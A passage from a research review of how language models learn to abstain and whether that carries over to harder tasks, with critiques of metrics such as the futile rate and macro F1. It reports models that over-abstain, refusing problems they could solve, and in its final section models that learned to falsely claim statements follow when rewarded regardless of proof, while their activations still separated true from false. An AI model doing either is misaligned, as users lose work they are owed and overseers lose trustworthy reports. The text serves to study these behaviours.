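Zhou and colleagues did hold out a harder level of TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Each question comes with a long document, and the model should reply "No Answer" if the document doesn't contain the answer. Easy questions, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974, tend to match dates stated in the text. Hard questions refer to time less directly, for example by asking about the "early 1980s".

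The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately on each level. They trained one version with SFT on the original questions and answers. They trained another to imitate written reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, and then trained it with GRPO. The table shows exact match, the share of responses identical to the reference answer.

| Method | Training questions | Easy test | Hard test |
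|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Easy | 1.81% | 2.66% |
| SFT | Hard | 3.98% | 3.95% |
| Reinforcement learning | Easy | 42.74% | 29.84% |
| Reinforcement learning | Hard | 27.88% | 26.67% |

After reinforcement learning on Easy questions, the model scored slightly better on Hard questions than a model that had trained on them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the small model could not get enough useful reward from the Hard set, but that explanation depends on the reward. The scores for reinforcement learning within each level are identical to those they report for a reward based only on word overlap with the reference answer. When the reward also counted exact matches, training on Hard questions raised the Hard score to 35.75%, compared with 29.84% in the table.

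These scores don't show whether the model learned when to abstain, because exact match counts correct answers and correct abstentions together. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on a set in which half the questions had no answer, and it then replied "No Answer" to all 2,866 questions in the Easy test. It still scored 11.24%, because 322 of those questions had no answer. A score of 29.84% on the Hard test could therefore include many correct abstentions or hardly any.

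The supervised scores are even harder to interpret. All four are below 4%, so on Easy questions both supervised models did worse than a model that always abstains. Zhou and colleagues suggest that SFT taught the model to write answers similar to the reference but not identical to it. On BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact wording, the SFT model scored 0.514 on Hard questions after training on Easy questions and 0.518 after training on Hard ones. The reinforcement-trained model scored 0.642 and 0.641. By this measure, learning from Easy questions carried over to Hard ones about equally well under both methods. But BERTScore doesn't separate abstentions from answers either.

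Zhou and colleagues counted abstentions when they compared reinforcement learning with SFT at each difficulty level. On Easy questions, reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions. One reinforcement-trained model abstained on 123 of the 322 questions without an answer, but also on 228 that had one. On Hard questions, the reinforcement-trained model answered more of the questions it should have declined than the SFT model did. The researchers suspect that abstaining correctly is harder on these questions than giving a speculative answer. Abstention may therefore get worse as questions get harder, but the comparison didn't test how a model trained on Easy questions handles Hard ones.

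Even a full count would not measure the limits of the model's ability, because TimeQA calls for abstention only when the document lacks the answer, as in a question about Anna Karina's husband in 1966 and 1967, after her divorce in 1965. The reward for "No Answer" is likewise 1 if the document lacks the answer and 0 if it contains one, while an incorrect answer can still earn partial credit for overlapping words. A model that is certain the document contains the answer therefore does best by answering, even when the question is too difficult for it.

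### From AIME to olympiad problems

Yang and colleagues tested more directly how abstention relates to difficulty. They used Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems with difficulty ratings, to test the version of Qwen3-4B that had learned self-assessment from mathematics problems.

The model chose to solve 90.7% of the problems in the easiest band and 5.8% in the hardest. The share fell almost linearly with difficulty, with an R² of about 0.94 across bands. Macro F1, which scores the individual decisions, was 0.67, compared with 0.80 in the main experiment, where the test problems came from the same sources as the training problems.

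The training problems aren't rated on Omni-MATH's difficulty scale, so it is unclear how much of this is extrapolation. Many of them were hard, with 860 of the 2,260 (38%) coming from AIME. The hardest olympiad problems are harder than anything on AIME, so the top bands probably go beyond the training set, while the lower ones overlap with it. The model had presumably learned to delegate many AIME problems, since a model of its size fails many of them. It may then have been able to delegate an olympiad problem just by recognizing that it resembled the hardest problems in training.

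The falling curve shows that the model responded to difficulty, but not that it gave up on the right problems. It attempted only 5.8% of the problems in the hardest band, which could reflect excessive caution or overconfidence, depending on how many it could solve. If it could solve 25% of them, it gave up on at least three-quarters of the problems within its reach. If it could solve only 2%, about two-thirds or more of its attempts were at problems it couldn't solve.

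A model can also respond to difficulty in the right direction but by much too little. Wang and colleagues' model, for example, became far less accurate on harder mathematics but only slightly less confident. The model Yang and colleagues tested changed its behaviour much more sharply between the easiest and hardest bands. Its macro F1 of 0.67 also suggests that many of its individual decisions were right, although a model could get much of that score by attempting the easy bands and delegating the hard ones.

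The drop from 0.80 to 0.67 has several possible explanations. The model may have been worse at judging unfamiliar problems, or Omni-MATH may contain more problems near the edge of its ability, where judgement is difficult. The mix of solvable and unsolvable problems also affects the score. Macro F1 and the model's success rate for each band would help separate these explanations. The curve also covers only one trained model, so it can't show whether SFT would have produced a flatter curve.

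### Longer games of Minesweeper

In Minesweeper, the player opens cells on a grid that hides mines, and each open cell shows how many of its neighbours contain one. Arora and colleagues used a 6 × 6 grid with six mines. The model wins if it uncovers all 30 safe cells within a limited number of turns. Opening a mine or making an invalid move ends the game and counts as an error. If the turns run out first, the game counts as a fallback, the equivalent of abstaining. The model therefore has to decide on every turn whether it has enough information to risk opening another cell.

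The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 250 steps on boards that take six to eight turns to solve, with a limit of eight turns per game. They then tested it on 500 new boards that take six to 12 turns to solve, with a limit of 12. They trained one version for each of four values of c, the reward for a game that ends safely but unfinished. When c is 0, the model is rewarded only for winning.

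| Reward for a safe, unfinished game (c) | Won | Error | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

With c at 0.5, the model made about a third as many errors as the version without a fallback reward. Of the games it didn't win, 27% ended in an error, compared with 52%. It also won more often, although greater caution normally leads to fewer successes.

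Over the 500 boards, the version with c at 0.5 had 55 fewer errors, 50 more wins and five more unfinished games, so most of the improvement came from playing more safely rather than from stopping early more often. Arora and colleagues suggest that the fallback reward steers the model towards safer positions, which are easier to win from.

The fall in errors is more convincing than the rise in wins, because errors decline steadily as c increases while the share of wins dips, jumps and dips again. Some of that unevenness may be chance, since there was only one training run for each value of c.

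The reward for a safe ending also needed a suitable algorithm to work. When the researchers used RLOO with c set to 0.5, the model left every game unfinished. It could do this without risk because choosing a cell that is already open uses up a turn and changes nothing.

The version trained only to win made errors much more often in the second half of the game. Its reward may explain this. Early in a game, a careful move keeps a win within reach, so a risky one offers little benefit. Later, careful moves may no longer be enough to finish in time. An unfinished game earns this model no reward, the same as hitting a mine, so at that point a risky move can't reduce its reward.

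Suppose one turn remains, and the model estimates that the only move that could finish the board has a 10% chance of working. If only winning is rewarded, the gamble has an average reward of 0.1, while a safe move gets 0. If ending safely gets a reward of 0.5, the safe move is better. GracefulRL doesn't follow such thresholds exactly, but the version with c at 0.5 made far fewer errors near the end, including on the last turn.

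Difficult boards may add to the late errors, since long games are the ones the model couldn't finish quickly. But the version with the fallback reward also played long games and remained cautious. Some of those games were longer than any in its training, so its caution extended at least a little beyond the games it was trained on.

The test boards were only partly harder than the training boards. The grid and the number of mines stayed the same, and some test boards needed no more turns than those in training. The selection method probably favoured boards that needed more turns, because the researchers kept a board only if a player choosing at random among provably safe cells failed to finish within the limit. But they report one set of results for all 500 boards, so the advantage on boards that needed nine or more turns could be larger or smaller than the average.

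Minesweeper also resembles Countdown in that a model can verify a step before taking it, which makes caution easier to carry over. The researchers chose boards that a player can finish by logic alone. A model that opens only cells it has correctly proved safe will never hit a mine, however long the game lasts, even if it can't predict whether it will win. Such caution would offer less protection on harder tasks where a model can't verify its steps in advance.

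Arora and colleagues didn't test a supervised model on these boards, so their results can't settle Guan and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning extrapolates where supervised learning fails. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on a harder level than the one in training, but their scores don't distinguish abstentions from answers.

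## What difficulty-graded test sets can and cannot show

A test set sorted by difficulty seems well suited to studying extrapolation. Puzzles such as Countdown work well because extra numbers lengthen the search without requiring new knowledge. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes an exhaustive search that repeatedly combines two of the remaining numbers into one. With four numbers, there are 1,152 possible paths. The same calculation gives about 2.8 million paths for six numbers and about 26 billion for eight.

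Fresh puzzles are also plentiful. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports about 12 million solvable puzzles in its six-number version. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to a newly generated puzzle, whereas solutions to old AIME problems are easy to find online. A program can also check any answer exactly, which matters because a puzzle can have many valid solutions, as *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out.

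These strengths let researchers measure precisely how often a model succeeds at each level. Measuring whether it knows when it will succeed is harder.

### More abstention without better judgement

Suppose a model can solve 90 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones. For simplicity, assume it always solves these tasks when it tries and never solves the others. At both levels, it abstains on 80% of the tasks it can't solve and 10% of those it can.

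| | Easy level | Hard level |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can solve | 90 | 20 |
| Abstains on a solvable task | 9 | 2 |
| Abstains on an unsolvable task | 8 | 64 |
| All abstentions | 17 | 66 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 16 |
| Share of abstentions that were right | 47% | 97% |
| Futile rate | 11% | 20% |

The model abstains almost four times as often at the hard level only because more of the tasks there are ones it can't solve. This also makes its abstentions look far more accurate, even though it is no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

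A model could produce an even steeper curve without distinguishing the tasks it can solve from those it can't within each level. Suppose it can't solve 10% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, and it detects the level and abstains at random at those same rates. Its overall abstention rate would be right at both levels, but out of 100 hard tasks it would, on average, abstain on 16 of the 20 it could have solved and attempt 16 of the 80 it couldn't.

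Combining the difficulty levels makes this model look better than it is. Over all 200 tasks, it abstains on 72% of the unsolvable ones and only 23% of the solvable ones, so someone who saw only these totals might conclude that it judged each task fairly well.

Yang and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut using 490 mathematics problems from three sources of very different difficulty: 300 from GSM8K, 100 from MATH500 (a set of competition problems) and 90 from AIME. They shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, which kept the number of attempts per source but broke the link between each decision and its problem. If a model recognised only the source, shuffling should make no difference on average.

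The real decisions beat the shuffled ones for all six models, by 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points of macro F1, so the models' decisions depended partly on the individual problem. But the real decisions scored between 0.75 and 0.89, so the shuffled ones must have scored at least 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for a model that attempts the right share of problems at random. Much of the models' apparent self-assessment could therefore have come from recognising the source. Shuffling decisions in the same way within each difficulty band of Omni-MATH would show how much of the falling curve there is due to the band alone.

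### REIN's rising curve

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily readers can conclude too much from a difficulty curve. The researchers trained models to reason, write a short reflection on whether the reasoning is reliable, and then answer or reply "I don't know". After a brief supervised stage, they used GRPO on GSM8K, with 16 attempts at each problem. The reward favoured abstaining if none of the 16 was correct and penalised it otherwise.

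They then tested a 7B model on MATH problems, which people had sorted into five difficulty levels. Reinforcement learning had used only school arithmetic, so most of these problems were probably harder than the training problems.

| MATH level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 3.2% | 8.5% | 15.1% | 22.4% | 31.8% |

Huang and colleagues say this pattern confirms "calibrated knowledge-boundary awareness". Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the difficulty levels only approximate what the model can answer, and conclude that the model doesn't refuse at a uniform rate. The pattern supports this weaker conclusion but not the claim of calibrated awareness.

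Their other results help explain why. They made 64 attempts at each problem and treated it as beyond the model if none was correct. On MATH, the model abstained on 65.7% of the problems beyond it, and these made up 78.4% of its abstentions. It abstained on 17.3% of all problems, so these figures imply that about 21% of the problems were beyond it and that it abstained on about 5% of the rest.

If those two rates, 66% and 5%, applied at every level, and the share of problems beyond the model rose from about zero at level 1 to 44% at level 5, the curve would look almost the same as the published one. Except at level 1, where the abstention rate of 3.2% is slightly too low to fit, the published curve is what one would expect from a model whose judgement gets neither better nor worse as problems get harder.

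The same figures also suggest that the model recognised more than a problem's difficulty level. Its highest abstention rate at any level was 31.8%, so if it had abstained at random within each level, it would have abstained on at most that share of the problems beyond its ability. It abstained on 65.7% of them, so it must have distinguished between individual problems within a level.

This conclusion depends on how the researchers measured the boundary. In training, they count an abstention as an unsuccessful attempt. Suppose a model abstains in 95% of its attempts at a problem but is right 40% of the time when it does answer. Only 2% of its attempts succeed, so a group of 16 has a 72% chance of containing no correct answer. The reward would then favour abstaining on a problem that the model can often solve. If the 64 test attempts also came from a model that was free to abstain, the boundary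 used to judge the model would depend partly on how often it abstained.

The boundary is also lenient. A problem counts as within the model's ability if it gets at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, and a problem that it solves 1% of the time has a 47% chance of that. The model could therefore follow the boundary reasonably well and still make many errors. It answered 83.5% of the MATH problems and got 61.0% of those right. If it abstained on all the problems it didn't answer, about two-thirds of its failures were wrong answers and the rest were abstentions.

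To support their claim about calibration, Huang and colleagues would need to report how often the model succeeds at each difficulty level when it has to answer. They would also need to report how often it abstains on problems it usually solves and on those it usually fails.

### What the futile rate hides

In Guan and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B had a futile rate of only 5% on Sudoku puzzles after RFT because it abstained in 95% of its responses. It solved none of the puzzles, and the researchers call the low rate a trivial result.

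The futile rate can also mislead when a model abstains sensibly. In the worked example, it nearly doubles from the easy level to the hard one although the model's judgement is unchanged, because the rate includes needless abstentions among the failures that the model handled well. The easy level has nine needless abstentions and only two wrong answers, which makes its rate look low, while the hard level has two needless abstentions and 16 wrong answers.

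This effect could explain the rise that Guan and colleagues interpret as a failure of supervised learning to extrapolate. With the same two abstention rates, 80% and 10%, and three hypothetical levels at which 1.6%, 20% and 80% of the tasks are unsolvable, the futile rates would be 2.8%, 14.3% and 19.5%. These are close to RFT's futile rates at four, six and eight numbers, which were 2.8%, 14.4% and 20.4%.

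This calculation uses invented shares of unsolvable tasks, so the match doesn't prove that RFT's judgement stayed constant. But the calculation shows that a sevenfold rise is no evidence of worse judgement on harder puzzles.

The few failures at easy levels may also come from very few puzzles. Guan and colleagues sampled eight responses to each puzzle, so if CaRL had 51 failures on four-number puzzles, all 51 could have come from seven puzzles. Researchers learn less about a model from eight responses to one difficult puzzle than from single responses to eight different puzzles.

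### Risk and coverage at each level

A risk-coverage curve avoids several of these problems. Coverage is the share of tasks that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Researchers rank the answers by confidence and plot how risk changes as they accept less confident ones. According to Yang and colleagues' survey, El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010.

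Plotting a separate curve for each level makes it easy to spot a model that recognises only the level. Such a model abstains at random within a level, so its risk there stays the same however few tasks it answers. In the worked example, its curve would be flat at 10% for the easy level and at 80% for the hard one. The model with some real judgement answers 83% of the easy tasks with a risk of 2%, and 34% of the hard ones with a risk of 47%. Users would therefore find nearly half of its hard-level answers wrong, which a futile rate of 20% doesn't suggest.

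A curve that combines difficulty levels can slope downwards merely because the model answers more of the easy tasks. Huang and colleagues' risk-coverage results have this limitation because they cover whole test sets, but they still allow a rough comparison of an easier set with a harder one.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model answers everything | 88.1% | 55.0% |
| Correct among its most confident 80% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
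| Correct with a perfect ranking | 100% | 68.8% |
| Discrimination | 0.86 | 0.79 |

By dropping its least confident answers, the model achieved about 61% of the possible improvement on GSM8K but only 51% on MATH. It abstained more on MATH, the harder set, and was somewhat worse at judging its answers there. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the model had trained on GSM8K but not on MATH.

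These curves require a confidence score for every answer. A model that only answers or abstains gives one point per difficulty level, unless researchers can make it more or less cautious, as Arora and colleagues did by changing the instruction.

### Whether the levels measure difficulty

The difficulty of a Countdown puzzle depends only partly on how many numbers it has. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) also varies the size of the numbers and targets. One of its puzzles has only three numbers, but the solver must make 936 from 467, 55 and 524.

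A number puzzle's difficulty also depends on whether the solver must use every number. *LLM-First Search* (2025) defines its levels as three, five and seven numbers, but lets the solver leave some out. Its example asks for 10 from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the printed solution takes four steps, although 2 × 5 would be enough. Under this rule, an extra number can never make a solvable puzzle impossible. If the solver must use every number, each extra one has to fit into the solution, so a five-number level may be much easier when numbers can be left out.

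Puzzles with the same rules and size can differ greatly in difficulty, so size predicts a model's average success rate but not whether the model can solve a particular puzzle. Guan and colleagues begin their paper with a puzzle that DeepSeek-R1 failed, which asks the solver to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model claimed a false solution, and the researchers suggest that it should have admitted it could not reach the target. But the puzzle has a solution, (5 + 6 − 8) ÷ (1 + 9), which a solver might find quickly by thinking of 0.3 as 3/10.

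Human ratings have a similar weakness. MATH and Omni-MATH rely on people's judgements of difficulty, and Huang and colleagues sort another set, ARC-Challenge, by school grade. A problem that defeats most students because it needs an unusual trick may be easy for a model if the trick appeared in its training data. If a model's abstentions matched its own limits perfectly, they would therefore follow the human ratings less smoothly than those of a model that had only learned the ratings. The close fit between Yang and colleagues' abstention curve and the Omni-MATH ratings is not in itself a sign of self-knowledge.

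Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from solvers' results instead. In its simplest form, a solver with ability θ has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)) of solving a task with difficulty b. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Researchers could give the same tasks to many models and estimate abilities and difficulties together, which would put puzzles of different sizes on a common scale. But this version of the theory assumes that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. To judge whether one model abstains at the right times, researchers still need that model's success rate on each task.

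### Unfinished attempts and noisy labels

A fixed token limit lowers measured success rates most at the hardest levels, because responses there are longer. Huang and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens during reinforcement learning. If a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, all 16 attempts will fail and the reward will favour abstaining. The model then learns which problems it can finish within the limit, and may abstain needlessly when a user allows longer responses.

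Token limits also make the futile rate harder to interpret. Guan and colleagues sort every response as correct, abstaining or incorrect, so an attempt that runs out of tokens has to count as incorrect. An unfinished attempt may annoy the user with a delay, but it doesn't mislead them with a false answer. Such attempts were common enough in their survey of finished models that reporting them separately could change the results. Repeating the hardest level with twice the limit would show how many of those problems the model really couldn't solve.

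Success rates based on a few attempts are also imprecise. Huang and colleagues calculate how high a model's true success rate could be, with 95% confidence, when every attempt fails. The upper bound is 17% after 16 attempts and 4.6% after 64. By the same formula, it is 45% after five attempts, the number Yang and colleagues used. The model could have almost a 50% chance of solving a mathematics problem that they label unsolvable, though most such problems will have much lower success rates.

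In Huang and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of attempts from four to 16 increased the accuracy of the boundary labels on MATH from 72.1% to 85.3%. If accuracy was measured against their 64-attempt boundary, labelling every problem as solvable would have been right about 79% of the time, more often than the labels from four attempts.

Label errors are concentrated near the boundary of a model's ability, where a label can be essentially random. A difficulty level with many borderline tasks will therefore have noisier labels, and a model will score worse there even if it judges its ability as well as it does at other levels.

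### A test that could settle the question

*Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* tests what it calls out-of-distribution performance on Countdown by holding out 10% of the target values. This shows whether a model can handle new targets, but not whether it can solve harder puzzles. A better test of extrapolation could train on Countdown puzzles with four, five and six numbers and hold out those with seven and eight.

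The held-out levels shouldn't be too hard. If a model solves almost none of the eight-number puzzles, always abstaining is the right policy, and the test can't show whether the model distinguishes the puzzles it can solve from those it can't. Researchers could adjust the range of numbers until the model solves perhaps 20% to 50% of the puzzles at each held-out level.

After training, researchers should measure each model's success rate again on every test puzzle, with many attempts and a high token limit. The model should have to answer every time, so that abstaining isn't mistaken for being unable to solve the puzzle. A separate run would record whether it chooses to answer or abstain.

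Researchers could then shuffle those decisions among puzzles of the same size, as Yang and colleagues did with problems from the same source. If the model has learned its limits, its original decisions should be clearly better than the shuffled ones at the held-out sizes. Researchers could also compare puzzles of different sizes that the model solves equally often. If it abstains on most six-number puzzles that it solves one time in ten, it should do the same on eight-number puzzles that it solves one time in ten. Abstaining more on the larger puzzles would suggest that it was reacting to their size.

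A fair comparison of reinforcement learning and SFT would need the same puzzles, a similar number of abstention examples at each training level and an equally thorough search for good settings for both methods. SFT should also have access to rewritten failures like those in CaRL. Huang and colleagues controlled for some differences by giving their trained baselines the same starting models, data and form of fine-tuning. One baseline was R-Tuning, which uses SFT to teach a model to say "I don't know".

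On MATH, the 7B model trained with REIN, the reinforcement learning method, answered 51% of all problems correctly, compared with 41% for the R-Tuning version. But the futile rate, the share of failures that ended in a wrong answer, was almost identical, at 66% and 65%, if every response without an answer counts as an abstention. The results aren't broken down by level, so they can't show how either method's judgement changes with difficulty.

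The test would also need more puzzles than the 100 per level that Guan and colleagues used. If a model can solve 20 of 100 puzzles at a level and abstains on two of those 20, its true rate of needless abstention could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Several hundred puzzles per level would narrow this range. Several training runs per method would guard against chance results, such as the 14B model getting worse at Countdown after training for accuracy.

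If the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than shuffled versions of their own decisions at the held-out puzzle sizes in every run, and the SFT models did not, that would directly support Guan and colleagues' claim about extrapolation. If both did better by similar margins, the learned limit would carry over to harder puzzles, but the choice between reinforcement learning and SFT would not explain it.

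## Whether models track their own ability or general difficulty

A model may abstain more often on hard problems because training has taught it to recognise problems that almost all language models get wrong, rather than the limits of its own ability. Training may also have made it more or less likely to answer any problem, regardless of difficulty. Either change, or both together, could be mistaken for knowledge of its own limits.

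The view is plausible because models tend to fail on the same problems. Yang and colleagues measured how often three small models solved each of 722 Python programming problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The success rates of OLMoE-1B-7B, which comes from a different developer and was trained on different data than the Qwen models, had a correlation of 0.67 with those of Qwen3-1.7B and 0.53 with those of Qwen3-4B. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from OLMoE's success rates accounts for 44% of the variation in the smaller Qwen model's rates and 28% in the larger's. Little of the rest is measurement noise, since success rates from one half of the attempts agreed almost perfectly with those from the other half.

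A sense of how hard problems are in general would help a model decide what to attempt, but it would miss many of the model's own strengths and weaknesses. A model that relied on it would keep attempting easy-looking problems on which it was unusually weak, and would keep declining hard problems after learning to solve them.

### What shuffling rules out

The shuffling test described earlier bears on a simple version of the deflationary view, in which a model recognises only a problem's source. Shuffling decisions within each source lowered the macro F1 (out of 100) of all six models. The drop was largest for Qwen3-4B, from 80.1 to an average of 70.5 over 100,000 shuffles, and smallest for OLMo2-13B, from 88.6 to 85.1. None of the six drops is likely to be due to chance.

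A perfect set of decisions would score 100. Qwen3-4B's real decisions closed about a third of the gap between the shuffled score and 100, OLMo2-13B's closed 23%, and the other four models fell between the two.

However, this test can't distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of general difficulty. AIME problems vary in difficulty, and a model that attempted the easier ones would do better than if its decisions were shuffled, even if it ranked the problems as any other model would.

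### A second model as a control

Yang and colleagues used OLMoE to test whether models track their own ability or general difficulty. They took versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B that had learned to solve or delegate mathematics or science questions, and asked them to make the same choice for the 722 programming problems. They then checked whether the decisions followed each model's own success rates or OLMoE's.

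Since the two sets of success rates overlap, the researchers used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together after accounting for a third. One way to calculate it is to fit one straight line that predicts a Qwen model's decisions (1 for attempting, 0 for delegating) from OLMoE's success rates, and another that predicts the Qwen model's own success rates from OLMoE's. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two lines' errors, which are the parts that OLMoE's success rates don't predict.

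If d stands for the decisions, s for the model's own success rates and o for OLMoE's, the formula is

(r_ds − r_do × r_so) / √((1 − r_do²)(1 − r_so²)),

where r_ds is the ordinary correlation between d and s, and so on. For the 1.7B model trained on mathematics, the published figures imply that the decisions had an ordinary correlation of about 0.40 with its own success rates and 0.33 with OLMoE's. The formula then gives (0.40 − 0.33 × 0.67) / √((1 − 0.33²)(1 − 0.67²)), or about 0.26.

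The table gives the partial correlations in both directions. Its last two columns compare the macro F1 of each model's decisions with that of a rule that delegates the same number of problems but picks those OLMoE solves least often.

| Model and training | Own success, given OLMoE's | OLMoE's success, given own | Macro F1, model | Macro F1, OLMoE rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
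| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In every row, the decisions followed the model's own success much more closely than OLMoE's, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. Once a model's own success rate is known, knowing OLMoE's barely helps predict the model's decisions. This is the best evidence in the study that the models learned something specific to themselves.

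The effect is still modest. After accounting for OLMoE's success, a model's own success explains 5% to 10% of the remaining variation in its decisions about whether to attempt a problem, based on the squared partial correlations. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because a yes-or-no decision can't perfectly match a gradual success rate, especially when the models chose to attempt 83% to 92% of the problems.

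The comparison with the OLMoE rule also suggests that general difficulty plays a large role. Before training, the 1.7B model attempted every problem and had a macro F1 of 0.36, while the 4B model attempted nearly every one and had 0.41. The OLMoE rule achieves between 70% and 77% of the improvement from training. Someone who knew how many problems to delegate, and which ones a different model fails, could therefore get most of the benefit without knowing how the Qwen model does on individual problems. However, the rule needs 32 attempts by OLMoE at each problem, and the Qwen models did better after only reading the problem.

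OLMoE is also an imperfect measure of general difficulty. Suppose it fails two problems on all 32 attempts, but most models like Qwen3-4B can solve the first and not the second. A model with a good sense of general difficulty would attempt the first and delegate the second. The analysis would count this as knowledge of the model's own ability, because OLMoE's success rate is the same for both. Yang and colleagues also found that the Qwen models could tell solvable from unsolvable problems among those that OLMoE solved about equally often, but this check has the same weakness. The average success rate of many models would be a better control than any single model's.

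### Swapping one model's decisions for another's

In a third test, Yang and colleagues used one trained model's decisions to determine which problems another model should attempt. The table shows the share of problems the first model chose to attempt minus the share the second could solve, in percentage points. A positive number means too many attempts.

| Model making the decisions | Share attempted | 1.7B solver (78.2% solved) | 4B solver (81.8% solved) | 8B solver (82.0% solved) |
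|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.5% | +0.3 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.1% | +11.0 | +7.3 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2% | +11.0 | +7.4 | +7.2 |

The average size of the difference was 4.9 points when a model made decisions for itself and 7.2 when it made them for another model. But this advantage comes entirely from the 1.7B model. Its decisions suited the 4B and 8B solvers better than those models' own decisions did, and swapping decisions between the 4B and 8B models had almost no effect.

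The test also doesn't measure which problems a model attempts, so a model that attempted a random 78% of them would match the 1.7B solver very well. Yang and colleagues call the result suggestive and don't claim it establishes self-knowledge on individual problems. Scoring every decision against each solver's success on that problem would make the swap far more informative.

### When training teaches a habit

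An experiment on school mathematics gives the deflationary view stronger support. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, with a prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ. The penalty λ differed in each condition.

Such a reward makes answering a problem worthwhile when the chance of success is above λ/(1 + λ). Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. At that average success rate, answering and abstaining earn the same when the penalty λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. In Bottman and Oblomkov's theory, training should tip the model from answering to abstaining at this critical penalty, provided its success rate stays fixed. They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties and then tested it on 500 new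 problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Relative to critical | Success rate needed | Problems abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 times | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 times | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model answered nearly every problem at the three lower penalties and almost none at the highest. Below the critical penalty, it answered most of the problems on which its earlier success rate had been too low to justify an answer. A model that judged each problem separately would abstain only on problems where its success rate was below the required level.

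At the highest penalty, 9.4 for a wrong answer, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Many of these problems must have been nearly certain successes. On one with a 98% success rate, answering would have scored about 0.79 on average (0.98 − 0.02 × 9.4), while abstaining scored 0. Eight successes don't guarantee a success rate above 90%, however, since a problem the model solves 70% of the time has about a 6% chance of being solved in all eight attempts.

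The size of the penalty helps explain the collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so large penalties were not scaled down. At the highest penalty, abstaining scores an average of 4.2 points more than answering (0.5 × 9.4 − 0.5) on a problem that the model solves half the time, while answering scores only 1 point more than abstaining on a problem that it always solves. If each update changes the model's willingness to answer problems in general, the penalties on harder problems will outweigh the rewards on easier ones, and the model will stop answering both.

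Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in a related experiment on logic puzzles, where the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one puzzle pushed the model's verdicts on other puzzles in the same direction by almost the same amount, whether or not their statements followed. They compare this to shifting a single bias that all the puzzles share. They didn't report this measurement for GSM8K, so the explanation of the collapse there is likely but unproven.

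The run just above the critical penalty is harder to interpret because the model was somewhat selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest. Five successes out of eight is 63%, below the 75% that this penalty requires, so the model abstained mostly on problems that had looked too hard for it, but it still answered 89% of them.

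Some of those answers may have been justified by the end, because the model got better at mathematics as it trained. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps. Abstaining on hard problems would raise that figure even if the model hadn't improved, but accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model kept answering because its ability rose above the threshold. They would have to measure its success rate on each problem again after training to find out how many of its answers were unwise.

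These results come from one small model, with only one run at each of the two middle penalties. They show that rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to abstain indiscriminately, but other training has produced more selective behaviour. In Arora and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, for example, a more cautious instruction removed most of the wrong answers but few of the correct ones, which could not have happened if the model had abstained equally often on all problems.

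### What the model represents before it answers

A model may also have information that its answers don't reflect. Bottman and Oblomkov found an example in their logic puzzles, where the model received a fixed reward for claiming that a statement followed, even without a valid proof. In ten runs, the model ended up making this claim about at least 80% of the statements that did not follow.

The researchers examined these models' activations with a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning and left unchanged. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the run. But the scores of the statements that didn't follow had risen so far that most were now above the probe's original cut-off for statements that did. The models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of statement, even though their answers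 no longer did. The probe measured whether a statement was true, not whether the model would succeed, but a model's activations could similarly keep track of its own limits after its answers stopped reflecting them.

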